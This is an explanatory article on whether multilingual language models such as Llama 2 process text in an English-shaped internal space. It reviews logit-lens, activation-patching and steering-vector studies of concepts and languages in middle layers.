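# English-Centered Representations in Multilingual Language Models and the Diversity of Concepts

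## How a language model processes text in many languages

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It produces an answer by repeating this prediction, adding each new piece to the text as it goes. Developers train these models on enormous collections of mostly English text, yet the models can hold a conversation in French, Chinese or Turkish. Researchers only partly understand how. When they take the numbers inside a model partway through its processing of a French or Chinese prompt and convert them into words, the words are often English. The French or Chinese word appears only near the end of the computation.

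Some researchers conclude that multilingual models work internally in English. Others think that a model's middle layers hold concepts that belong to no language, and that English words are the nearest labels for them. Still others think that much of the English found inside these models comes from the method used to inspect them. Languages divide the world up differently, so a model that represents everything using English distinctions could lose some of the distinctions its users make in other languages.

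### From a prompt to the next token

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, a short list of French words, each with its Chinese translation beside it. The last line has the French word "fleur" (flower), followed by the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark. The correct continuation is 花, the Chinese translation of "fleur".

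The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that it reads and writes. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training, and Llama 2's list has 32,000 entries. Many common words have their own entry, while other words are split into several tokens. Among the test words that Wendler and colleagues collected, 55% of the French words were single tokens, compared with 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024), a study of what a model's token list reveals about its training text, notes that Llama 2 uses the same token list as the first Llama, whose training text was mainly English but included Wikipedia in 20 languages. Quechua, Yoruba and Māori are not among the 20, so a word in any of them is probably split into more tokens than its English translation.

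Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the model takes from a lookup table. The vectors have 4,096, 5,120 or 8,192 numbers, depending on which of the three sizes of Llama 2 one runs. Call the vector for the token at position *i* $h_i^{(0)}$. The model's layers, of which there are 32, 40 or 80, update the vectors in turn. Layer *j* computes

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + c_i^{(j)}, \qquad c_i^{(j)} = f_j\big(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\big)$$

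The new vector at position *i* is the old vector plus a correction *c*, which the layer computes from the old vectors at position *i* and every earlier position. The function $f_j$ has two main parts, an attention step that brings in information from earlier positions and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. A hidden state is the vector a model holds for a position after a given layer. Every layer adds to the vector without changing its number of entries, so a hidden state from the middle of the model has the same format as one from the end.

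In the flower prompt, the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, the opening quotation mark. That vector starts out representing only a quotation mark. By the last layer, it has to contain whatever the model needs to pick 花, including which word to translate and into which language.

The output step multiplies the hidden state from the last layer, *m*, by a matrix *U* that has one row for each token in the list. This gives every token *t* a score, or logit, $z_{it}$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

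$$z_i = U h_i^{(m)}, \qquad P(x_{i+1} = t \mid x_1, \dots, x_i) = \frac{e^{z_{it}}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_{iv}}}$$

A token's score is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as that token's row of *U*. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. If the list held only the tokens 花, "flower" and "mountain", with scores of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

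### What Llama 2 learned from

Nothing in these formulas refers to a language. Training sets the values in the lookup table, the layers and the matrix *U*, adjusting them until the model predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. The mix of languages in that text therefore matters a good deal, but few developers disclose it. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) gives the share of documents in each language. Wendler and colleagues converted some of these shares into token counts by multiplying them by the two trillion tokens in the whole collection, and the table does the same for the other rows. The counts are rough because they assume that documents are about equally long in every language.

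| Language | Share of documents | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English | 89.70% | 1.8 trillion |
| Unknown, partly program code | 8.38% | 170 billion |
| German | 0.17% | 3.4 billion |
| French | 0.16% | 3.2 billion |
| Chinese | 0.13% | 2.6 billion |
| Quechua, Yoruba, Māori | not listed (each below 0.005%) | under 100 million each |

English documents outnumbered German ones by more than 500 to 1. The 26 other languages that Meta lists, including German, make up just under 2% combined. Meta's list omits any language below 0.005%, from which *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) infers that Arabic and Hebrew fell below that threshold. The same inference applies to Quechua, Yoruba and Māori, which are low-resource languages, meaning they have little digital text to train on. The inference is uncertain because Meta's language detector assigned a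 label only when its confidence was at least 0.5, so some text in these languages may be in the 8.38% labeled unknown.

Newer models are trained on more languages. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) puts the multilingual share of Llama 3's training data at 8%, and *Data Mixture Inference* estimates that 48.5% of the text used to create the 27,744 entries that Meta added to Llama 3's token list was not English. But *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) had widely used open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) generate 100,000 sequences each, and estimated the languages of the training data from the output. By that measure, the models are still strongly biased toward English.

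### Reading, copying and pushing hidden states

A hidden state consists of several thousand unlabeled numbers, and researchers have developed several methods for finding out what it contains. The three most important here all require access to a model's internals, so nearly everything researchers know about the middle layers comes from open-weight models rather than closed commercial ones.

**The logit lens** applies the model's final output step to a middle layer. It takes the hidden state after layer *j* and treats it as if it were the last one:

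$$P^{(j)}(x_{i+1} = t) = \text{softmax}\left(U h_i^{(j)}\right)_t$$

Models rescale the final hidden state just before the output step, and *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) includes the same rescaling in its definition of the lens. For the flower prompt, the lens gives "flower" in the middle layers of Llama 2 and 花 at the last layer.

The lens shows which word one can read from a hidden state at that depth. Any part of the vector that is perpendicular to every row of *U* has no effect on the scores, although later layers may still use it. Researchers also use the lens to assign a "latent language" to the middle layers, based on whether the words it gives are English, Chinese or something else. Other probes (methods for extracting information from hidden states) can assign a different language. Bayazit and colleagues stress that a latent language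 is always inferred with some such method rather than observed directly.

Being able to read "flower" from a hidden state does not prove that the rest of the computation depends on it. **Activation patching** tests for dependence by interfering. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt *S* and on a target prompt *T*, and during the second run overwrites one hidden state with its counterpart from the first:

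$$h_{i}^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

Here *i* and *i′* are the chosen positions in the two prompts. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler et al., 2024) uses a source prompt that asks for the Italian word for "book" and a target prompt that asks for the Chinese word for "lemon". If the patched run outputs "libro", the copied vector carried both the concept and the output language. If it outputs "limone", the vector carried only the language.

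Patching shows what information later layers use. But it copies the whole vector at once, so patching alone cannot identify which part of the vector caused the effect. To narrow this down, researchers have to choose prompts that differ in only one respect.

**A steering vector** goes a step further, since the researcher builds a new vector and adds it to the hidden states while the model runs. The usual recipe needs a set $D^+$ of prompts that show some property and a set $D^-$ that lack it. The steering vector for layer *j* is the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets, and α sets how hard to push:

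$$v^{(j)} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h^{(j)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h^{(j)}(x), \qquad \tilde{h}^{(j)} = h^{(j)} + \alpha v^{(j)}$$

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built a steering vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks. They then prompted Llama 2 with the opinion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea when they added the vector at layer 13 (α = 2) and declined to recommend the diet when they subtracted it (α = −2).

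The method assumes that a property such as sycophancy corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which researchers have found such directions. Successful steering shows that moving hidden states along a direction can change the output. It is weaker evidence about what the model does unaided, since an added vector could work by a route that the model does not normally take. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the intended property, and the average then includes those differences too. This matters for cultural steering. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) builds the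 two sets from versions of the same question, for instance with and without a sentence stating where the user lives.

### Which space, and whose concepts

The dispute over the role of English involves two questions that are easy to confuse. One is which space the middle layers work in, and there are three main hypotheses about this.

Under the English-centered hypothesis, a multilingual model does its most important processing in representations close to English and translates into the output language at the end. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) argues that models make their key decisions in a representation space closest to English, whatever the input and output languages.

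The shared hypothesis is that the middle layers form a concept space, where inputs with the same meaning lie close together whatever their language. English "cat" and French "chat" would have nearly the same representation there. Dumas and colleagues make this precise by writing the hidden state for a concept *C* in a language ℓ as a sum, $z_C + z_\ell$, whose two parts lie in separate subspaces, so that one can change the language without changing the concept. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also argues for a shared representation, with language-specific decoding in the later layers.

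Under the language-specific hypothesis, the middle layers stay organized by input language, so the representation of a French sentence about flowers is closer to those of other French sentences than to that of its English translation. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, identified the input language from every layer of a small Llama model for about 200 languages, but they do not rule out that these layers also represent concepts independently of language.

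These hypotheses overlap. Wendler and colleagues' flower prompt is often cited in support of the English-centered view, but they concluded that Llama 2 works in concepts, and that these concepts are biased toward English because the model was trained on much more English than other languages.

The other question is whether the space holds the concepts of the user's language or only their nearest English counterparts. A space is English-shaped if the meanings and distinctions of English organize it, whether or not anyone can read English words from it. For example, pumpkins are mostly green in Japan, while the familiar kind in English-speaking countries is orange. Veselovsky and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, and "green" when the question specified Japan. Both facts were available to the model, but its answers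 do not show what its hidden states contained when the question was in Japanese and did not mention a country.

Knowing how the middle layers represent different languages would not settle whether the model has the Japanese or the English concept of a pumpkin. If the layers are shared, so that the Japanese and English words for pumpkin lead to the same hidden state, that state could still represent either a green pumpkin or an orange one, though orange is more likely after training on a mostly English mix like Llama 2's. If the layers are English-centered and the logit lens gives "pumpkin", the part of the vector that the lens does not detect could still specify the Japanese kind. And if the input language is recoverable at every layer, the hidden state might still be an English concept plus a marker for Japanese, as in the sum $z_C + z_\ell$ when $z_C$ follows the English concept.

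Wendler and colleagues selected Chinese words that have a single-token English translation, and translated those into French, German and Russian. This suited their purpose, because they needed to tell the two languages apart in the output. But for "flower" or "snow", the French concept and its nearest English counterpart are practically the same, so an experiment with these words cannot show which one the model uses. Showing this would require culture-specific concepts that speakers of one language use routinely but no single English word expresses. A model trained on very little Quechua, Yoruba or Māori text may never have learned such concepts, and their absence from the middle layers would then be little evidence of English influence there.

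## The view that models decide in an English-shaped space

The case for this view comes mainly from two studies of open-weight models. Before Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2, many researchers and journalists assumed that such models think in English and translate at the last moment, but nobody had checked by looking inside one. Wendler and colleagues found English in the middle layers and drew a cautious conclusion. A year later, Schut and colleagues examined four newer models as the models wrote whole sentences. They made the stronger claim that the models choose meaningful words in a space close to English before finding the words of the user's language.

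### Three tasks with one right answer

To tell which language a hidden state resembles, a researcher needs to know in advance what the next word should be, and that word must belong to only one language. The token "an", for example, occurs in English, French and German text, so finding it in a middle layer wouldn't identify the language. Wendler and colleagues therefore wrote three kinds of prompts in which only one continuation was obvious.

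The flower prompt is an example of the translation task. It gives four solved pairs, such as "neige" (snow) and 雪, before "fleur". The repetition task has the same layout with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy 花. In the cloze task, the model sees two solved examples and then fills a gap in a sentence, such as one about something that people give as a gift and find in gardens. GPT-4 wrote the English versions of these sentences, and the researchers translated them with DeepL.

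Their 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, and the English translations are one token each, so the logit lens gives the probability of both directly at every layer. Many German, French and Russian words consist of several tokens, and for these the researchers added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the word. In these three languages, they also dropped any word that begins with the same token as its English translation (French "photographier" and English "photograph" share "photo"), which left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

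They also chose the plain logit lens over the tuned lens, a variant that learns a correction for each layer so that its reading matches the model's final output. Because the final output for the flower prompt is Chinese, the tuned lens would tend to show any English in the middle layers as Chinese, hiding what the researchers were looking for.

### From "fleur" to "flower" to 花

On the translation and cloze tasks, all three sizes of Llama 2 showed the same pattern. The lens gave almost no probability to either the Chinese word or the English one during the first half of the layers. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly, overtook it and rose sharply over the last five layers. The flower prompt is one example. The researchers found the same order with German, French and Russian as the output language, and in Mistral-7B,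 a model from a different developer.

The probabilities alone do not show how much of a hidden state has to do with words at all. For this Wendler and colleagues introduced a quantity called token energy. Write $u_t$ for the row of the output matrix *U* that belongs to token *t*, and *v* for the number of tokens. The token energy *E* of a hidden state *h* is then given by

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

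The numerator measures how closely the hidden state lines up with the token vectors on average, and the denominator measures how closely the token vectors line up with one another. At 100%, a hidden state would line up with the token vectors as closely as a typical token vector does. When the value is low, most of the hidden state lies in directions that barely affect the lens's output.

The researchers combined token energy with entropy, which measures how undecided the lens is. With 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits, when every token is equally likely. An entropy of one or two bits corresponds to a choice between two and four equally likely tokens. In the 70B model, the largest Llama 2, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

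| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Likelier word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

The researchers interpret these results as three phases of processing. In layers 1 to 40, the model processes its input by joining fragments into words and words into larger units. In layers 41 to 70, it has a concept, and the lens's predictions become confident because the hidden state is now near the words that could express that concept. Token energy stays low, which they take to mean that the hidden state also holds a lot besides the next word, such as the context and the language to answer in. In layers 71 to 80, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and drops information it no longer needs, so token energy rises just as the lens switches from English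 to Chinese.

They illustrate this with a simplified three-dimensional picture in which every vector lies on a globe. The token vectors sit on the equator, with English words on one side and Chinese words on the other. A second direction along the equator stands for a concept, sweetness in their example. The hidden state starts at the north pole, equally far from every word, and moves down toward the concept. There it is closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because, in this picture, English word vectors point more strongly in the concept's direction. The last layers then move it around the equator to the Chinese word 甜.

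Wendler and colleagues think Llama 2 translates "fleur" into 花 through concepts biased toward English. The lens output could also be read as showing that the model first translates "fleur" into the English word "flower", but they reject this reading because so much of the hidden state lies outside the directions that correspond to words. They accept English as a pivot in a semantic sense but not in a lexical one.

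Token energy supports part of this view, since it shows that a middle-layer hidden state contains much more than an English word. It does not show that the remainder is an abstract concept, because token energy would be just as low if the remainder held only grammar, position and instructions about the output language. "Do Llamas Work in English?" acknowledges that little is understood about how the concept space is structured. The English bias it measures is that hidden states are closer to English token vectors than to Chinese ones, which leaves open whether the concepts themselves are English-shaped.

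### Words with their own token

The repetition task fit this pattern less well. When Llama 2 had to copy a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese token rose together with that of the English one, or faster. In the other languages English still came first, but the input language caught up earlier than in the other two tasks. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the token list may be responsible. All of their Chinese words have their own token, whereas most of the Russian and German ones do not, and the detour through English seems weaker where a language has tokens of its own. If so, part of the English in the middle layers comes from the developers' choice, before training, of which words get a token.

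A small test with Estonian makes this less certain. Only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token in Llama 2, so the detour through English should have been strong. But on the copying task, the Estonian word overtook the English one in the middle layers, as the Chinese word had. Copying a word may demand less of the model than translating it, however the word is tokenized. The paper suggests instead that the model may have to understand that the task is copying before it can do it, which would explain why English appears at all.

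Estonian is also the closest this study comes to a low-resource language. The smallest Llama 2 succeeded much less often at translating into Estonian than into the main languages, but the lens showed the same route through English. On the cloze task, the model never gave the right answer at the last layer, although the right English word had a slight probability in earlier layers. The method needs a model that can do the task, so it is probably even less useful for Quechua, Yoruba and Māori in a model like Llama 2. The Estonian translation result suggests that the lens would show English in the intermediate layers when a model can translate into these languages, but that evidence comes from one language, one task and the smallest model.

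### Whole sentences in four newer models

Single words in a fixed template are far from how people use language models, so Schut and colleagues let models write freely instead. They tested Google's Gemma-2-27B, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B, Llama-3.1-70B, and Aya-23-35B, which Cohere built for multilingual use, in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin Chinese.

They used GPT-4o to produce a dataset of 72 target words, each with ten example sentences and ten unfinished prompts in every language. Native speakers then corrected the dataset. The prompts allow different endings, so "She took a", for example, could continue with "bus" or "walk". They had each model write 720 sentences and applied the logit lens at every layer as the model produced each word.

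Given the French for "The boat sailed smoothly on the", Llama-3.1 continued with text about the calm water of a lake and the sun. In the middle layers, the lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced "eau", "lac" and "soleil", but it showed no English for "du" or "le". In a Dutch sentence about people who grow their own fruit and vegetables, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" (to grow), which the researchers take as a hint that the model plans words ahead in English.

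To quantify such observations, Schut and colleagues gave GPT-4o each generated word and the English words that the lens had found, and asked it to pick the closest English word and grade the match from 1 to 5. They counted a grade of 4 or 5 (a close synonym or an exact translation) as routing through English, and checked 100 of the judgments by hand. The table gives the share of generated words that met this criterion and the number of main training languages the paper lists for each model.

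| Model | Training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

Even in Aya-23, half of the words had an English equivalent somewhere in the layers. These shares are probably overestimates, because GPT-4o could choose from everything the lens found and its instructions allowed loose matches. One example in the instructions counts "how" as a close synonym of Dutch "waarop" (on which). Some words, like "water" in Dutch, are also spelled the same in English, so a match doesn't show which language the lens found. This applies to about a fifth of the Dutch and French target words but none of the German or Mandarin ones, yet all four languages have similar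 shares of words with English equivalents. The researchers looked only for English, so the figures do not show how often a Spanish or Italian equivalent would have appeared.

The averages fall as the number of training languages rises, as expected if the training data makes the middle layers English, but individual languages do not follow this pattern. Aya-23 routed more Dutch words through English than Llama-3.1 did, although Dutch is among the main training languages of Aya-23 and not of Llama-3.1. Within Llama-3.1, French and German had higher shares than Dutch and Mandarin, although Meta lists only French and German of the four. Schut and colleagues suggest model size as another factor, since smaller models have less room for separate representations. However, Aya-23 has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1 and routed a smaller share of words through English. The token list, which Wendler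 and colleagues suspected, does not explain the ranking either, because Gemma-2 has single tokens for more of the target words than any other model and routed the most.

The results are hard to extrapolate to languages with less text. The study treats Dutch and Mandarin as lower-resource languages, though both have far more text online than Quechua, Yoruba or Māori. If Llama-3.1 routed a smaller share of Dutch words than French words through English, one cannot assume that the share rises as the amount of text in a language falls.

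Nouns and verbs often came up in English first, but prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did in Aya-23 and Llama-3.1. The lack of a single English equivalent may explain this for some grammatical words, such as French "du", which combines "of" and "the". But the lens also did not show "the" for French "le" or "and" for Dutch "en". Schut and colleagues conclude that models decide the meaning of a sentence in a space close to English and handle its grammar in the language of the prompt. Wendler and colleagues could not have seen this difference because their test words were nearly all nouns.

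### Steering with English vectors

To test whether the English in the middle layers affects the output, Schut and colleagues steered the models while they wrote. They used two vectors at once, one for the topic and one for the output language:

$$v_{\text{topic}} = h(\text{love}) - h(\text{hate}), \qquad v_{\text{language}} = h(\text{Dutch}) - h(\text{English})$$

Each *h* is an average over sentences, as is usual. For words without an obvious opposite, such as "thermodynamics", the researchers subtracted the average over a general set of sentences. They could build the topic vector from sentences in any of the five languages and add it while the model continued a Dutch prompt. They counted steering as successful if the continuation contained the target word and did not stutter or become incoherent.

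Steering vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the target language, in Dutch and the other languages. The researchers argue that if all languages shared one space, a vector's source language should not matter, so they infer that the models select topic-related words in English. Vectors for the same topic from different languages were still similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which rose when the researchers added the language vector. They attribute the remaining difference to a language-specific part of each vector.

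This is stronger evidence than the lens provides, because it shows that English-derived directions affect what a model writes in Dutch. The inference from there to an English space is weaker, because it assumes that a steering vector's effectiveness depends only on the space it acts in. Effectiveness also depends on how accurately the vector, which is estimated from a limited number of sentences, captures the model's representation of a topic. A model trained on much more English than Dutch presumably represents English sentences about animals more clearly than Dutch ones, so the English vector could be a more accurate estimate of a direction that all the languages share.

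Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*. They built steering vectors for metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm in six languages, and used each to make four models write more figuratively in the other languages. They then split each language's own vector into the part it shares with the average vector of the other languages and the remainder. The average vector worked at least as well as the language's own vector, and the remainder worked worse. English had no obvious advantage. When Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote in English, vectors from other languages raised the share of figurative texts from 10.2% to 26.0%, while the English vector raised it to 21.9%.

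Some of the best vectors for Qwen3-8B came from Bengali. They raised the figurative share in other languages by an average of 18.9 percentage points, compared with 6.7 for German vectors. Part of this gap arises because each average excludes the source language, so the Bengali average omits Bengali text, which was the hardest to steer. Still, it is implausible that Qwen3-8B works in Bengali, which suggests that the best source of vectors need not be the language of the space. The comparison with Schut and colleagues is limited because metaphors differ from topics and the models differ too. A direct test would average topic vectors from several languages other than English and check whether the result matches the English vector.

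The set-up may also have favored English. The researchers tried topic vectors at every fifth layer and reported results for the best ones. Only 20 to 40% of layers allowed successful steering, and the English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. A vector that works over a wide range of layers is more likely to do well in such a search, because a narrow range can fall between the layers tested. Working over a wide range would also be useful in itself, so the advantage of English is still real, but the search could make it look larger.

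*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) draws a different conclusion from similar results. When Llama-3 was given a thousand Chinese passages from Wikipedia, its hidden states from layer 17 until layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself, so Wendler and colleagues' finding also holds for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues also steered with English, which, according to Schut and colleagues, worked about as well as steering with the language of the text, or slightly better. Wu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a shared space "scaffolded" by the dominant training language, meaning that the space can be partly read through that language's words.

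These positions are closer than their wording suggests. If concepts are shared but lie nearer to English, as Wendler and colleagues propose, then English vectors should steer somewhat better than others. The steering result is evidence against a space that treats all languages exactly alike, which Wendler and colleagues never claimed. Patching experiments test more directly whether languages share concepts. Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile their results with the earlier ones. A model may encode a concept in several ways and use only some of them when it writes, or a task with one correct token may require different processing than open-ended text does.

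### Mixing two languages in one hidden state

One more experiment by Schut and colleagues sits awkwardly with their main claim. They asked the models for the capitals of countries in several languages, and found that the models store such facts in roughly the same layers whatever the language. If a hidden state is the sum of a fact and a language, then a mixture of the Dutch and English hidden states should leave the fact intact:

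$$\alpha\, h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) + (1-\alpha)\, h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

The researchers fed such mixtures to the later layers with different values of α. The models still named the right capital about as often as they did in the two languages separately, with accuracy generally between the two. This suggests that the languages share a representation of "Ottawa", and the researchers agree. They put more weight on the language of the answers. All four models were most likely to reply in English, which the researchers count as further evidence for an English-centered space.

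However, a model can prefer English at the output without using English in its middle layers. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that in two models, pushing text toward English was much easier than pushing it away, and that removing the vector for the current language, Chinese or Spanish, made the models revert to English. The paper suggests that the dominance of English in training biases the output matrix, so late layers must keep suppressing English while the model writes in another language. When Dutch and English hidden states are mixed, the Dutch signal is weaker, and that alone could make the output English. In the same paper, steering a Spanish refusal toward English produced a refusal in English, so the language changed but the model's decision to refuse did not.

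## The view that models use concepts that belong to no language

Refusals that persist when the language changes suggest that a model may represent what it expresses separately from the language it uses. Dumas and colleagues tested this for single words with activation patching. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the flower prompt, where they used the logit lens.

### Copying a concept from one prompt into another

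The main experiment used Llama 2 7B and pairs of translation prompts with different words and languages. For example, one prompt translates German "Buch" (book) into Italian, and the other translates French "citron" (lemon) into Chinese, each after five solved examples. The researchers made 200 pairs from a list of everyday things that are easy to draw. They used BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, to accept every possible translation, so "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" were all correct for "shop".

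They ran the book prompt and copied the hidden state at its last position, the opening quotation mark, into the same place in the lemon prompt. They did this for one layer at a time:

| Layer copied | Likeliest answer | What the copied vector specifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬 ("lemon" in Chinese) | neither Italian nor "book" |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | Italian |
| 16–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | Italian and "book" |

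Up to layer 11, copying the vector did not change the answer, even when the source prompt's examples were in random languages and the model had no way to infer an output language. The vector seems only to mark where the translation belongs in these layers. From about layer 12, it specifies the output language, so copying it changes the answer's language from Chinese to Italian. It does not yet contain a concept, and the later layers still take "lemon" from the French word earlier in the prompt. From about layer 16, it also contains the concept, and the model answers as if it had received the book prompt.

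The "limone" stage was less pronounced in Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5, which suggests that these models determine the language and the concept in overlapping layers. Dumas and colleagues note that other researchers found the opposite order when models recall facts, so the order may depend on the task.

The researchers considered two explanations for these results. If language and concept are separable, the model works out the output language, identifies a concept that is the same for every input language, and expresses it in the output language. If they are entangled, the model has a German concept of "book" and a French one, and translates each into Chinese in a different way. For ten languages, a model with separable concepts would need ten ways of turning concepts into words, one per output language, while a model with entangled concepts would need 90, one for each ordered pair of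 languages.

The combination missing from the table is "book" in Chinese. By the time the vector at the last position contains "book", it also specifies Italian as the output language, so copying it cannot change the concept alone. The researchers therefore copied the hidden state of the last token of "Buch" over that of "citron" at every layer from a chosen one to the last. When they started at any layer up to 15, the model answered 书, the Chinese word for "book". This shows that the concept can be changed without changing the output language, but it does not rule out entanglement, because the copied vector could still represent a specifically German concept of "book" that the model translates into Chinese.

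### Averaging five languages

To distinguish the two explanations, Dumas and colleagues gave the model the same concept in several languages and averaged the hidden states. If each hidden state is a sum of a concept and a language, the average of *k* of them is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

If the model represents concept and language separately, averaging the vectors for one concept across five languages preserves the concept component $z_C$, which is the same in every vector, and blends the language components. If concept and language are entangled, the vectors share no common $z_C$. Their average would then be a mixture of five different vectors, and one would expect the model to translate it worse than any one of them.

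Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and copied the average into a French-to-Chinese translation prompt. The probability of 书 was higher than with the German vector alone. The average also worked better in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. The number of vectors does not explain the improvement, because averaging over five different sets of solved examples for the same language pair did not help. Dumas and colleagues think that some words lead the model to the right concept more reliably than others, and that averaging brings out what most of the vectors have in common.

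This is good evidence against fully separate concepts for each language, but it does not show that the model's concepts are completely separate from language. Vectors that are merely similar across languages could also have a usable average, and Dumas and colleagues say that finding subtler entanglement would take finer probes. In addition, Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so part of the average came from the Chinese word for "book".

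Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this overlap by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt from the average. For a prompt from French into English, they averaged over 42 language pairs made from seven other languages. They also used 398 nouns instead of about 100, and counted an answer as correct only if the model produced the whole word. They tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. For most language pairs, and in most of the 26 stages of training they examined, the average gave translations at least as good as the model's own. This suggests that the concept space forms early in training.

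Körner and colleagues' error analysis weakens the claim that averaging improves translation. Without patching, EuroLLM copied French "coin" (corner) into English as "coin", and translated "femme" as "woman" where the dataset listed "wife". Some of the improvement from patching came from getting the model to translate words it would otherwise copy, or to choose the listed meaning of an ambiguous word. Spanish "esposa" means only "wife" when it refers to a person, so it could steer the model away from "woman". An average can therefore raise accuracy without representing the concept any better. The model could still use vectors from languages other than those in the prompt, which is hard to explain if its concepts are entirely language-specific.

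### Writing a definition from an average

A translation requires the model to produce only one word, so Dumas and colleagues tested whether the averaged vector contained enough information for a longer text. They wrote prompts that list words with short definitions, such as "apple" defined as a fruit with red, yellow or green skin, and end with a word that has no definition. They replaced the hidden states of that last word with the averaged vector for a different concept and let the model continue.

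The researchers inserted a concept's vectors into the model and had it define the concept. They then used a separate model to measure how close in meaning each definition was to the one in BabelNet. In English, Chinese and French, definitions written from the average were at least as good as those the model wrote when given the word itself. Vectors from translation prompts worked about as well as vectors from definition prompts, so the model seems to represent a concept similarly in both tasks. The average must hold more than one word's translation, though the nouns are so simple that nearly any dictionary would define them the same way.

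### A hub for text, sums and pictures

Wu and colleagues argue that a language model maps inputs with the same meaning to nearby hidden states, whether the inputs are sentences in different languages, sums, program code or images. They call this the semantic hub hypothesis, after a theory in neuroscience that one region of the brain combines information from vision, hearing and other senses.

They first compared the hidden states of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations. The models were Llama 2 and Llama 3; Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese text; and BLOOM, trained on a relatively balanced mixture of languages. In every model, the hidden states of translations were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers.

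Under the logit lens, the Llama models looked English in the middle layers, as Llama 3 had with the Chinese Wikipedia passages, while Baichuan-2 looked Chinese there even when the text was English. In BLOOM no language clearly dominated, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. BLOOM's hidden states were still similar for translations, so a model can represent two languages similarly even when the logit lens shows no particular language in its middle layers. The training data therefore organizes a model's representations around a dominant language only when the data has one.

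They used sums to test whether the similarity goes beyond matching words. "5+3" and "five plus three" had similar hidden states, as expected, since the digits and number words themselves have similar vectors. But "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with a different value. In the middle layers of Llama 3, the lens gave the English word for the missing number about as much probability as the numeral, and the numeral became more probable only after about layer 25.

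To test whether this affects the output, they took sums such as 4=1+3 and, just before the models wrote the last number, steered them with the vector difference between the English words "three" and "two". At the best steering strength, the models wrote 4=1+2+1 or its equivalent for more than 90% of 846 sums. They had evidently used the new number in the rest of the calculation, because a vector that only made the digit 2 more likely would have led them to write the false sum 4=1+2.

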